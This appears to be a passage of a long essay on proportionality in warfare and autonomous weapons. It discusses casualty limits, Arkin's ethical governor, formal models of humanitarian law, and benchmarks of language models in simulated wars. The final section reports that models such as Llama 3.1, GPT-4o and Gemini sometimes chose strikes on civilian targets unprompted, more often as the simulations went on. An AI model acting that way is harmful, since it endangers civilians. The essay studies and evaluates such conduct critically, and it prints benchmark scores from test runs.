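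Amichai Cohen, an Israeli law professor, argues in a response to the study that the rule was never meant to produce a number. He would judge commanders by whether they gathered intelligence, planned to reduce the harm, gave warnings where possible, left the decision to whoever knew most about the civilians, and investigated afterwards. He says that in the few international convictions for disproportionate attacks, the defendants had failed to take precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone merely because the toll was too high.

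Duties of this kind are easier to check, and software could help with several of them. But a commander could gather the intelligence, give every warning, choose the smallest suitable bomb and still kill 200 people to destroy one truck. Cohen's list does not explain why that would be wrong.

De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2022) argue in *In Bello Proportionality* that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. They suggest approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. On this view, one might ask whether a commander showed the restraint and honesty of a good officer, rather than whether he found the correct number. This explains how two conscientious officers can disagree without either being a criminal. It is less help to an officer who has to decide today, because good character does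 not tell him whether 100 deaths are too many. A targeting program also has no character in the ordinary sense, so one would have to judge the people who chose its settings.

### Limits set before the attack

A casualty limit replaces *kA* with a number fixed before anyone sees the estimate. If strikes above the limit need higher approval, the limit only determines who weighs the deaths against the advantage. If strikes above it are banned, the limit can prevent an attack, but attacks below it still need a separate judgement, such as whether damaging a truck justifies nine civilian deaths when the limit is ten.

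Limits on civilian deaths can change quickly. According to the officers who described Lavender, whose account the Israeli military disputes, the limit for an attack on a junior militant in Gaza fell from 15 or 20 civilian deaths to five after a week and later rose again. If they are right, the army probably changed its policy on civilian deaths, because the military value of a junior militant is unlikely to have fallen by two-thirds or more in a week and then recovered.

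J. D. Wright proposed setting limits in words, rating both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. Substantial harm for a marginal advantage is clearly excessive, and the reverse is clearly proportionate. Zając objects that commanders would then argue about what "moderate" means, and finds the same fault in a larger table by Ronald Arkin.

Zając doubts that software short of human intelligence could judge whether civilian deaths would be excessive. He proposes that a senior commander decide in advance how many civilian deaths a strike on a chosen target could justify. The machine would then estimate the harm and hold fire if the estimate exceeded that number. Human pilots already carry out strikes on similar terms. Zając adds that a pilot who wants the strike to go ahead might lower his estimate to fit the limit, while software has no such wish. That is an advantage, though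 the people who write the estimating software might also want strikes to go ahead.

The judgement also goes out of date. Zając thinks a rail link will probably be as important tomorrow as it is today, but a building may stop being essential to the enemy's defence within an hour. The commander therefore has to set an expiry time as well as a limit, and a machine still flying after that time should not attack.

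### Price tags on tanks

Some autonomous weapons would search an area for any tank or gun instead of flying to a chosen target. For these weapons, Zając proposes what he calls a price tag. Every few days, commanders would set the number of civilian deaths that destroying an ordinary tank could justify in a particular sector, and the weapon would apply that number to every tank it found there.

Suppose a machine may accept at most two expected civilian deaths for destroying a tank. It finds one tank beside an occupied house, estimates 1.4 civilian deaths and attacks. It finds another outside a block of flats, estimates 2.6 and moves on. If the second tank was about to fire on a field hospital, a human commander might have accepted the greater harm. The machine cannot detect this, and its limit reflects only the value that a tank has in almost any circumstances. Zając considers this an advantage,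 since a machine that ignores every special reason to attack will attack less often than a person would.

This doesn't hold if some targets are worth less than the tag assumes. An abandoned tank may look the same as a working one, and a unit that is about to surrender may still have its guns. If a quarter of the tanks in the sector are abandoned and destroying them achieves nothing, the average advantage falls by a quarter, and a tag of two should fall to 1.5. Zając agrees that commanders must allow for such errors. But even a corrected tag will permit some strikes that kill civilians and destroy only an abandoned tank.

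Marcus Wagner, another legal scholar, objects that nobody can know beforehand how valuable it will be to destroy a radar at a particular moment. Zając agrees when the value is set before a war, but not when it is set an hour or several hours before an attack. Militaries already rely on short-term forecasts when they fire torpedoes or artillery shells, which take time to arrive.

Amoroso rejects setting a number of civilian deaths that a target is worth, because doing so turns a moral judgement into a merely quantitative one. He cites Louise Doswald-Beck, who says that nobody can state that a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając agrees that nobody could defend a figure such as 241, but he argues that reasonable people would nearly always reject killing 100 civilians to destroy one tank and would in most circumstances accept killing one civilian to do so. If people could not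 make even those judgements, no human commander could apply proportionality either.

This answers the strongest form of Doswald-Beck's objection, but it leaves the designer with a range from one to 100, and the designer must give the machine a single number. The experiment suggests that commanders given the same facts could choose very different numbers. Zając compares price tags with triage and vaccine distribution, where doctors follow rules that specialists drew up in advance. The comparison supports deciding such questions beforehand, but it fits less well in another respect, because triage rules distribute help among people who need it, whereas a price tag permits an army to kill people who will usually gain nothing from the attack.

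### Two hundred strikes under the limit

Limits and price tags have a further weakness when an army uses them repeatedly. Suppose the limit is ten civilian deaths per strike, and a campaign consists of 200 strikes, each expected to kill five civilians. Every strike passes, and the expected total is

$$200 \times 5 = 1{,}000$$

The total death toll is much more predictable than the toll of any one strike. If the strikes are independent and each toll follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of five, about three of the 200 strikes will kill more than ten people, but the total will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100.

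EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* explains that the legal rule weighs the harm expected from a specific attack against the advantage of that attack, so it doesn't add up the deaths either. The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't* adds that an overall ratio of civilian to combatant deaths cannot by itself make a campaign proportionate or disproportionate, because the ratio also depends on things like how civilians move and how the enemy fights. This is a good reason not to infer 200 unlawful strikes from 1,000 deaths. But in this example the 1,000 deaths are the attacker's own forecast, so the commander knows the figure before the first strike.

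The thousand deaths might still be proportionate. If each strike destroys a missile launcher that would have killed 50 people, the campaign saves 10,000 lives. But if 50 of the targets are empty sheds, the strikes on them are expected to kill 250 civilians for almost no military advantage, and the limit will not have stopped any of those strikes.

A limit for each strike also encourages planners to divide their attacks. A single attack on a depot that is expected to kill 18 people exceeds the limit of ten, but two attacks on different halves of the depot, each expected to kill nine, do not. The ICRC's commentary partly addresses this by saying that an attack carried out in a concerted manner in many places can only be judged as a whole. An army that counts the advantage of the whole operation should therefore count all the deaths.

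Designers could add a limit for the whole campaign. If the limit were 600 expected deaths, the army could carry out only 120 of the 200 strikes. To decide which 80 to cancel, staff would need to rank the targets by military value, which is much easier than deciding how many lives each is worth. Somebody would still have to choose the limit, and commanders might come to see it as an allowance to use up. But they would at least notice the five-hundredth death, because they would have to keep a running total, which a limit for each strike doesn't require.

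### Fixing a number when experts disagree

Expert disagreement makes it hard to justify any number that a designer writes into a machine. A company that tried to avoid the choice by training software on experts' answers would still be making it, because a routine engineering decision about how to measure prediction error would change the permitted toll more than two-hundredfold. Minimising squared error would push the software's predictions towards the average answer, which for the headquarters was 11,448 civilian deaths because a few officers named enormous numbers. The predictions would move towards the median, which was 50, if the software minimised absolute error instead.

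A limit on civilian deaths that is set too high in software can also do more damage than one overly permissive officer, because it affects every machine that uses it and not just the strikes he approves. And if the enemy knows that the limit is ten, they can protect a tank by keeping 11 civilian prisoners beside it.

The argument for a fixed public rule begins from the same disagreement. Without a rule, whether a family near the headquarters survives may depend on which officer is on duty. A common limit would treat people in the same danger alike, and lawyers and commanders could debate it before they are under pressure. Publishing the limit would also open it to criticism. Kremnitzer suggests asking how many deaths among our own civilians we would accept as justified if the enemy had a similar advantage to gain. A government that has announced a limit of 20 civilian deaths can't evade that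 question, as it can when its standard only rules out "excessive" deaths.

Haque's view helps to decide where the limit should be. He argues that harming civilians is wrong unless it is proportionate, so an attacker needs decisive reason to believe that the harm is justified. In his view, an attack is morally impermissible if it is unclear whether it is proportionate. Most interpreters read the law as allowing such attacks.

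Haque's rule makes the designer's task easier. The limit only has to be low enough that an attack below it is clearly proportionate, so nobody has to find the exact point at which harm becomes excessive. Among the officers who named a number for the headquarters, the median was 50, but a quarter named 30 or fewer. If their disagreement reflects real doubt, a limit of 50 would not meet this standard, though a limit of five might. Zając believes that autonomous weapons used under his restrictions could satisfy both Haque's rule and the law, but this seems achievable only if commanders set their limits near the bottom of the plausible range.

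Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan point out that holding back can also do moral harm, because an attacker who refrains in every doubtful case may help an aggressor or leave its own civilians exposed to attack. They suggest that states might refrain in doubtful cases unless their existence is threatened, in which case they would act on their best judgement. This exception is dangerous, since governments at war readily believe that their existence is at stake. It also suits autonomous weapons poorly, because the machine cannot determine whether the threat is real and would have to rely on its owner's claim.

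The disagreement therefore counts against letting a machine attack whenever the expected civilian deaths fall below its limit. It counts much less against a low limit that only blocks strikes above it and leaves a person to judge the rest, because people who disagree about whether 30 or 200 deaths are acceptable can still agree to forbid 1,000. The person judging a strike would have to weigh the target's value against the expected deaths, and would need enough time to refuse.

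## Rule-based designs for restraining a weapon

Some designers have gone beyond a single limit on civilian deaths and written software that checks each proposed attack against a list of rules from the law of war. The most fully specified design is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin and two colleagues built at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2009 with money from the US Army. It is named after the governor that James Watt added to the steam engine to keep it within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the control software, which proposes actions, and the hardware that carries them out, and it can block any lethal action before the robot takes it.

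### What the governor checks

The governor first turns sensor data and mission orders into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It re-evaluates them each time the control software proposes an action, so it doesn't rely on what was true at launch.

It then compares the evidence with prohibitions, which describe when the robot must not fire, and obligations, which describe when its orders require it to fire. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in a long-term store, and changing them requires two-key permission. Rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may use its weapons, go into a short-term store for each mission. Every rule has a plain-English description, so an operator can see which one blocked an attack. Operators can override each rule with a switch that makes it active or inactive.

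One rule prohibits the robot from attacking an identified target that is close to a cultural landmark. The law behind this rule forbids attacks on the cultural property itself. The programmed version is stricter because it also protects enemy soldiers standing near a museum.

A target must also pass a confidence threshold. The perception software labels it as, say, a combatant or a non-combatant, and attaches a certainty *λ* to the label. Commanders set the minimum certainty *τ* before the mission. If *λ* is too low, the robot may not fire, but it can manoeuvre to get a better view. An attack goes forward only if

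$$\lambda \ge \tau, \quad \text{no } F_i \text{ is true}, \quad \text{and at least one } O_j \text{ is true}$$

where the $F_i$ are the active prohibitions and the $O_j$ the active obligations. If programmers leave out an obligation, the robot holds fire when its commanders wanted it to shoot. If they leave out a prohibition, it may shoot when it should not.

If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor changes the person's status to non-combatant and notifies friendly forces so they can take the person prisoner. This helps only if the sensors can recognise a surrender.

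### The search for the least damage

An attack that passes these checks goes to a collateral damage estimator, which searches for an acceptable weapon and release position. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every release position from which that weapon would succeed. It discards any position that breaks a prohibition. For each remaining position, it estimates the structural damage and the casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops, and it keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the target's importance, the estimator repeats the search with a less effective weapon. The governor blocks the attack if no weapon has an acceptable release position.

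A table fixes how much damage each level of military necessity can justify:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

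Arkin's team describe the values as purely hypothetical. Even so, the bottom row matters because it permits every level of expected civilian deaths, including "high", which has no upper bound. An officer who rates a target at 5 therefore removes the limit on civilian deaths, though the robot must still obey its prohibitions and choose the least harmful position for its weapon.

Zając objected that commanders would argue over what "moderate" means in such tables. The designers' own account supports his objection, since they describe the necessity of the same simulated mission as relatively low in one place and moderate in another.

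### A funeral and a taxi

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The drone's control software proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so only the governor could prevent an attack. The targets had a military necessity rating of 2, which permits at most low collateral damage.

In the first scenario, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside a kill zone and the software has identified them with confidence. But the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, and attacks near landmarks are prohibited, so the governor suppresses the attack and reports which rule stopped it. The drone then continues its mission.

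This result is humane, but the rule protects the cemetery rather than the mourners. If the soldiers had held the funeral in an open field, the rule would not have applied, and the safety of any civilians among the mourners would have depended on the damage estimate and the table.

In the second scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. Attacking the convoy breaks no prohibition, and the orders require the drone to engage enemy convoys. The estimator searches for a release position. It rejects one from which a GBU-12 bomb would damage the hospital, and it must also avoid the apartment building. It finds a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. Because the table permits low collateral damage, the governor allows the attack.

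The designers say the search follows Walzer's principle of due care, which asks attackers to accept risks to themselves in order to spare civilians. But the search covers only weapons, targeting patterns and release positions. It leaves out the option of waiting, although a moving convoy might soon leave a parked taxi behind.

Nor does the search find the least harmful weapon. It stops at the first weapon that passes, and it starts with the most effective one. In the team's invented figures, a GBU-12 has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and can harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire has only a 20 per cent chance, but its radius for civilian harm is 20 feet. If the four missiles succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

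$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59$$

A commander might well prefer a 59 per cent chance of success with the taxi unharmed to a 90 per cent chance with its passengers dead, provided the taxi was more than 20 feet from the convoy. The algorithm never compares these options because it has already accepted the bomb. This is a legal flaw as well as a moral one, since Article 57 requires attackers to choose means that avoid or minimise civilian harm. The flaw would be easy to fix by comparing all the acceptable weapons before choosing one.

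The protection for buildings also has a gap. The rule for the apartment building covers only structural damage, which a GBU-12 causes up to 500 feet away. A strike 1,000 feet from the building would satisfy the rule, even though the residents would be well within the radius for civilian casualties. Only the casualty estimate would then protect them.

### What the governor takes for granted

Arkin's team say they assume accurate target discrimination, which they believe will ultimately be possible. In both scenarios the drone has already identified the enemy correctly. A real governor would get its labels from a classifier like those that struggle in a town with few fighters. If the classifier labelled a column of refugees as a convoy with high confidence, the governor would treat the conditions of its order to engage convoys as met. If the governor had used the outdated American database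 in Minab, it would have had no record that the building was a school, so it would not have applied a ban on attacking schools.

The designers describe the damage estimate as utilitarian. It adds up different kinds of harm, but they do not explain how many damaged buildings or dead soldiers count for as much as one dead civilian. The prohibitions protect some places absolutely, but harm to the people in the taxi is only added to the total. Arkin's later argument that machines could behave better than soldiers depends on more than this prototype, which shows that the rules can run on a computer but provides no measured error rate.

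### A number for the law and a letter for anything more

Fifteen years or more after the governor, Arkin returned to the problem, this time to work on testing. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a score that commanders could use to judge how far they can trust a weapon to behave lawfully in a given use. DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research, funded the work. The paper is undated, but its latest reference is from May 2024, and it probably appeared after DARPA announced the first contracts that December.

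One method of assessing a weapon starts with the claim that it acts ethically. Since nobody can test this directly, the method divides it into claims about the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI, and divides those again until each claim is small enough to check against something observable. The weapon then receives a number and, optionally, a letter for each principle. For responsibility, for example, 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers stand for percentage improvements on that minimum.

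The letters stand for ethical abilities beyond the law. A is for double intention, the deliberate reduction of civilian harm. B is for honour, C is for assurance about the justice of going to war, and D is for help with difficult choices, such as what to do about openly hostile child soldiers. A weapon might score 2A for one mission and 0 for another.

The letter A is misplaced because Arkin and colleagues treat reducing civilian casualties as far as possible as care beyond what the law requires, when Article 57 already requires all feasible precautions to minimise them. A weapon that failed to use an easy way to spare civilians should therefore lose its 1 as well as its A. The letter could be reserved for those of Walzer's demands on soldiers that exceed the law, particularly accepting danger. The letter C is also doubtful, because no test of a weapon can establish whether its owner's war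 is just.

To produce the score, testers would rate the mission's ethical difficulty and the weapon's ethical capability before any trial, simulate many variants of the mission and grade what the weapon did, then combine the three results. The example is again the convoy between the hospital, the flats and the taxi. Varying it improves on 2009, because testers could move the taxi, fill it with children or make the sensors less reliable.

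The paper doesn't specify how many unlawful strikes a weapon could make in simulation and still score 1. Even if a weapon made no unlawful strikes in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, or about 30 unlawful strikes in 10,000 trials. This estimate also assumes that the simulated missions resemble real ones.

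The work belongs to a DARPA programme, ASIMOV, named after the science-fiction writer who invented the Three Laws of Robotics. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, including one for Lockheed Martin, where two of Arkin's co-authors work. Another went to the University of New South Wales, which is partnered with Arizona State University (Arizona State University, *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, 2025). The contractors are to build benchmarks and simulated scenarios. The programme excludes building weapons or the algorithms that control them.

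T. J. Klausutis, the programme's manager, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." DARPA announced aims rather than findings, and Arkin and colleagues describe a method under development without giving a score for any weapon. ASIMOV is therefore evidence that the US military wants to measure such behaviour, but it does not yet provide evidence that this can be done.

The programme's proposed measurements also need care. DARPA's *ASIMOV*, the agency's page on the programme, defines "military operational values" as principles that guide military personnel during operations, and makes adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the work. A commander may intend to spare civilians, or he may rate every target at 5. A benchmark that combined obedience and restraint in one score could give a good mark to a weapon that carried out a reckless plan.

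### Automating double effect

The governor counts harm but has no test for whether an attack uses a civilian's death as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, supply one. They work at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York, and the US Navy's research office paid for the project. Their program uses a formal logic that can express what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do, and it tries to prove that a proposed action meets these conditions:

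1. No rule forbids the action.
2. Its benefits exceed its harms by more than a fixed positive amount, *γ*.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad one.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good effect.

A fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, requires reasoning about situations that did not occur, and the paper leaves it for later work.

They tested the program on two versions of the trolley problem, a standard puzzle in ethics. A runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one version, the agent can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop it only by pushing one person in front of the trolley. The program counts each death as −1 and sets *γ* at 0.5, so killing one person to save two passes the second condition in both versions.

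The two versions differ only on the fourth condition. To check it, the program deletes every statement that mentions the person who would die and works out what happens without him. The trolley still changes track if nobody is standing on the other one, so his death there is a side effect. But if there is nobody to push, the trolley doesn't stop, so pushing him uses his death as a means. The program therefore permits switching the track and forbids pushing him. It needed about 40 logical formulas and at most a few seconds for each case.

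The same check separated the missile at the bus stop from the shelling of the farmhouse, but it can go wrong. Suppose the militia commander has a civilian driver, and killing the commander would prevent an attack he plans for tomorrow. The driver's death is a side effect. But if the program deletes every statement that mentions the driver, it also deletes the fact that he is driving the commander past the bus stop. Without that fact, the missile hits an empty road and tomorrow's attack goes ahead, so the program classifies the driver's death as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition is imperfect and becomes less intuitive when the cause and the effect involve the same objects. A better test would leave the driver in the car and check whether the plan would still work if he survived.

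The third condition is harder to apply to existing machines. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two driverless cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, although an observer would see no difference. Anyone checking a machine therefore needs access to its intentions as well as its actions.

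Identifying the intention is simple for a planning program that receives an explicit goal, since the goal can stand for the intention. In the trolley simulations, the programmers told the agent that it ought to save the two people, and the logic derived its intention from that. Testers can't check a system this way if it only turns sensor data into actions. They could ask it what it intended, but they would depend on an honest answer.

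The program also cannot handle uncertainty. Its logic treats each statement as either provable or not, so it cannot represent a 30 per cent chance that a building holds ten people. The program counts only effects that occur within a set time horizon. If the horizon is an hour after a strike on a power station, patients who die the next day do not count. Extending the horizon makes the test stricter, but only if someone has supplied statements about what a power cut does to patients.

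### A model of the law's tests

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, take the procedure that NATO commanders follow when they choose targets and turn its legal tests into formulas. The researchers divide the machine into two parts. One part, which could use neural networks, produces the inputs:

1. It lists the available attacks, including the choice of weapon and method.
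2. It removes attacks aimed at people or objects that the law protects.
3. It predicts the possible results of each remaining attack and their probabilities.
4. It gives each result a score for military advantage and another for the welfare of civilians.
5. It multiplies each score by its probability and adds them up to get expected scores.

The other part applies rules to these scores, and the rules are explicit so that people can check them. An attack has to pass five filters. If several targets offer the same advantage, the attack must be on the one that would involve the least harm to civilians. The harm must be proportionate. The attack must also have the best available ratio of advantage to harm, achieve the commander's minimum goals, and comply with weapons treaties. If more than one attack passes, the program ranks them by military advantage. If none passes, there is no lawful attack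 that meets the commander's goals, and the machine should not fire.

In an earlier paper, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, write the proportionality test as

$$\frac{IH}{MA} \le p$$

where *IH* is the incidental harm, *MA* the military advantage and *p* the highest acceptable ratio. This is the same test as $E \le kA$ with different letters, and it has the same missing exchange rate.

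To see how the filters interact, suppose *p* is two deaths per unit of advantage and the commander wants an advantage of at least 5.

| Attack | Advantage | Expected deaths | Deaths per unit | Filters it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot by day | 10 | 12 | 1.2 | Least harmful target, best ratio |
| Depot by night | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | Best ratio |
| Lone truck | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Commander's goals |
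| Village guard post | 2 | 6 | 3 | Proportionality, best ratio, commander's goals |

A lawyer would probably choose the depot by night. The model rejects it because the truck has a better ratio, but also rejects the truck because destroying it achieves too little, so no attack is left. The error protects civilians in this case, but commanders would soon switch off a system that made it. It occurs because the model applies each filter to the full set of attacks. If the model first removed the attacks that fail to meet the commander's goals or violate the treaties, and compared ratios only among the rest, it would choose the depot by night.

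The filter for equally valuable targets has the opposite weakness, because the 2023 formula compares the harm of two attacks only if their advantage is exactly the same. If bombing by night were slightly less accurate and scored 9.9 for advantage instead of 10, the daytime attack would pass this filter despite killing three times as many people. The earlier paper requires only a similar advantage, as the treaty does, but does not define how close the two scores must be.

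A more serious problem is in the 2023 proportionality formula, which reads

$$ev_{MA}(d) \le p \cdot ev_{Civ}(d)$$

Here $ev_{MA}$ is the expected military advantage of attack *d*, and $ev_{Civ}$ is the expected welfare of civilians, which falls as harm rises. For the same civilian harm, the formula as written permits an attack if its advantage is small enough and forbids it if the advantage is large enough. It could permit a strike that killed four civilians to destroy an empty shed but forbid one that killed four to destroy a missile launcher. This is almost certainly a slip, since the surrounding text and the earlier paper state the relation correctly. A reader can find the mistake quickly because the rule is written down, whereas the same mistake in a neural network might show up only in the network's decisions.

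Zurek and colleagues recognise that the rules are still the easy part. They assume a filter that separates lawful targets from protected people, although they accept that building it would require sophisticated recognition software. They expect this to be feasible soon for some tasks, such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones. They see scoring the results as the main technical and moral difficulty. A programmer could write a scoring formula, or a program could learn from many examples that people had scored. The people scoring the examples would face the same question that divided the academics and officers asked about bombing a headquarters.

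The model may be more useful in parts than as a whole. Zurek and colleagues designed each test as a separate module, so a commander could choose the target and judge proportionality, and delegate only the choice of the least harmful angle or fuse. That module would still need a correct count of the people living nearby, but not an estimate of how many lives a depot is worth.

Kwik and colleagues suggest that engineers measure how often the machine's sensors and predictions are right, and check its rules by formal proof. A proof could establish that the program never approves an attack whose estimated harm exceeds the limit, but not that the estimate is correct.

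### Can a program always check another program?

Formal checking also has limits. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a case in which a robot has all the relevant information and two choices, one of them clearly right, yet no program can always find the right one.

In their story, an engineer with a criminal past delivers new software for a railway switch and hands over its complete code. A robot guard should keep her in custody if the code could ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. So the robot has to work out what the code would do with every possible input.

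The argument rests on the halting problem, which Alan Turing's work in the 1930s made famous. Suppose a program *A* can determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input.

1. Use *A* to build a new program, *A′*. Given the text of any program, *A′* asks *A* whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If the answer is yes, *A′* runs for ever. If the answer is no, *A′* stops.
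3. Now give *A′* its own text. If *A* predicts that it will stop, it runs for ever. If *A* predicts that it will run for ever, it stops.

*A* is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. Englert and colleagues extend the result to the railway. Suppose the engineer promises that her software always finishes in time proportional to the length of its input. She could still write code that simulates another program for as many steps as the input has characters, and throws the switch only if that program stops within those steps. Every run would be short, but to determine whether any input will ever throw the switch, the robot would have to determine whether the other program ever stops, which is the halting problem again.

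In their wartime version of the story, terrorists have tampered with the software of some self-driving cars and caused mass crashes. The army sends drones to land on suspicious vehicles, read their autopilots' code and use deadly force only if the code is malicious. For some possible programs, any such drone will give a wrong answer or never reach one.

The theorem is sound, so no one can promise a machine that will make the right moral choice in every conceivable situation, but it matters much less for real weapons. It concerns a checker that must handle every program anyone could write, and Englert and colleagues concede that the failures might be rare and artificial. The ethical governor only compares a finite list of facts with a finite list of rules and searches a finite list of weapons and positions, and nothing in the theorem prevents it from finishing.

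Designers can also avoid the problem by refusing programs they cannot check. An army can require the manufacturer to supply a proof of safety with the code and reject the weapon if the proof is missing, so it need not decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. Englert and colleagues recommend this, although they would prefer that nobody developed such weapons. They do not claim that a human guard would do better than the robot.

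The theorem also does not force a drone to kill anyone by mistake. The drone could try one input after another until it found one that made the autopilot cause a crash, which would prove that the code was malicious. If the code was harmless, the search would never end, and a drone ordered to hold fire until it had proof would never attack that car. Some dangerous cars would get through during the search, which may cause terrible harm, but designers can choose which of the two errors to risk.

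That choice also answers a worry that Englert and colleagues raise about their own result, which is that a government might excuse an unlawful killing by its machines as a mathematically unavoidable exception. That excuse fails if the weapon could have held fire when it had no answer.

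## How language models treat civilians in simulated wars

The ethical governor has a list of prohibitions where an engineer can find the rule that protects a cemetery, but a language model has no such list. It learns to produce text by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of documents, and its developers then adjust it to people's preferences. How it treats civilians is a tendency, which may be strong in one situation and weak in another. The main way to measure that tendency is to put the model in many situations and count what it does. Armies already have a reason to want such measurements, since Maven reportedly uses a language model to help rank targets.

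### Ninety invented wars

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations of an air war that begins when a country called Oceana attacks its neighbour Eastland. The same language model plays these two countries and four others. Each country chooses up to three actions a day for 14 days, from a list that runs from peace talks to air strikes. Of the 30 actions on the list, five are strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets (such as power stations and railway stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians) and five on civilian targets. The list describes the actions frankly. For example, the description of the strike on a refugee camp mentions "extensive civilian harm", so a model that chooses it has been told that it would harm civilians.

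OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 each played 30 simulations, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. Drinkall used four measures:

- the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation
- the average number of strikes on dual-use targets per simulation
- the average casualty value of the civilian and dual-use strikes, using a fixed number of deaths for each kind of target
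- the highest casualty value in each simulation, averaged over the simulations

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | Average casualty value, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
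| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

Llama 3.1 also had the highest peak casualty values. It struck civilian targets in a larger share of simulations than GPT-4o or Gemini did, and that lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini could be. With only thirty simulations, Gemini's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 34 per cent. The region made little difference to how often the models struck civilian targets.

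These figures look less alarming compared with random choice. Six countries taking three actions a day for 14 days take 252 actions, and about 43 of those would be strikes on civilian targets if the models chose at random. Even Llama 3.1 chose fewer than four such strikes. The models therefore treated hospitals differently from railway stations, but did not reliably avoid striking hospitals.

The civilian strikes also came in clusters. In simulations that had any, the average works out to about five for Llama 3.1 and Gemini, and four or five for GPT-4o. So the models differed mainly in how often they started bombing civilians, and much less in how many strikes followed. One possible explanation is that a first strike on a city invites retaliation or imitation, because each country reads a history of earlier actions.

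Such strikes became more common as the wars went on. Across all models, the chance that a turn included at least one such strike rose from 2.5 per cent in the first four turns to 25.3 per cent in the last five, and it reached 47.3 per cent for Llama 3.1. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 to 27.7. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed most of this, which matters for an army that plans to consult the same system throughout a campaign.

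### Deaths the models never saw

The published action descriptions give no expected deaths, so the models had no number to accept or reject. A model that chose a railway station over a port received a casualty value of 30 instead of 19, though nothing in its instructions indicated that more people would die at the station. Drinkall still interprets these values as a model's tolerance for civilian harm.

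The death figures are rough. Drinkall averaged the deaths in the three deadliest events for each kind of target in a database of recent conflicts. For hospitals, these events killed 471, 100 and 60 people, an average of 210, but without the largest the average would be 80. The paper's main table also lists 86 deaths for a refugee camp, while its appendix lists 64. Drinkall accepts that the values are useful only for comparing models. Even in those comparisons, the rise from 16.5 to 27.7 may reflect a small change in the mix of targets. The five dual-use targets average 14 deaths and the five civilian ones 136, so if the models chose evenly within each group, an increase in the civilian share from 2 to 11 per cent would account for the rise.

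Strikes on military targets have no casualty value, so a model could bomb an airbase beside a crowded town every day and score as well as one that bombed nothing. The test therefore doesn't measure proportionality. It also doesn't measure whether a model can recognise a civilian target, because the test labels every target correctly, whereas the planners in Minab had a wrong label.

The set-up probably encouraged violence too. Half the available actions were strikes, and in its profile Oceana saw military dominance as the clearest path to security. The instructions told the models to treat their decisions as having real consequences for human lives, but did not mention the law of war. Drinkall acknowledges that the scenario and the list of actions probably had a substantial influence. The study also had no human players for comparison, and officers who knew they were playing a game might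 have bombed some civilian targets as well. The results still support the modest conclusion that each model sometimes chose to attack civilians without being asked to.

### Plans for real battles

For *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine models for a plan of action. The compliance score is the share of applicable legal constraints that a model's plans respected, counting only the scenarios it agreed to answer.

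| Model | Type | Compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Commercial | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Commercial | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Commercial | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Large, open | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Large, open | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Large, open | 75.6% | 5.1% |
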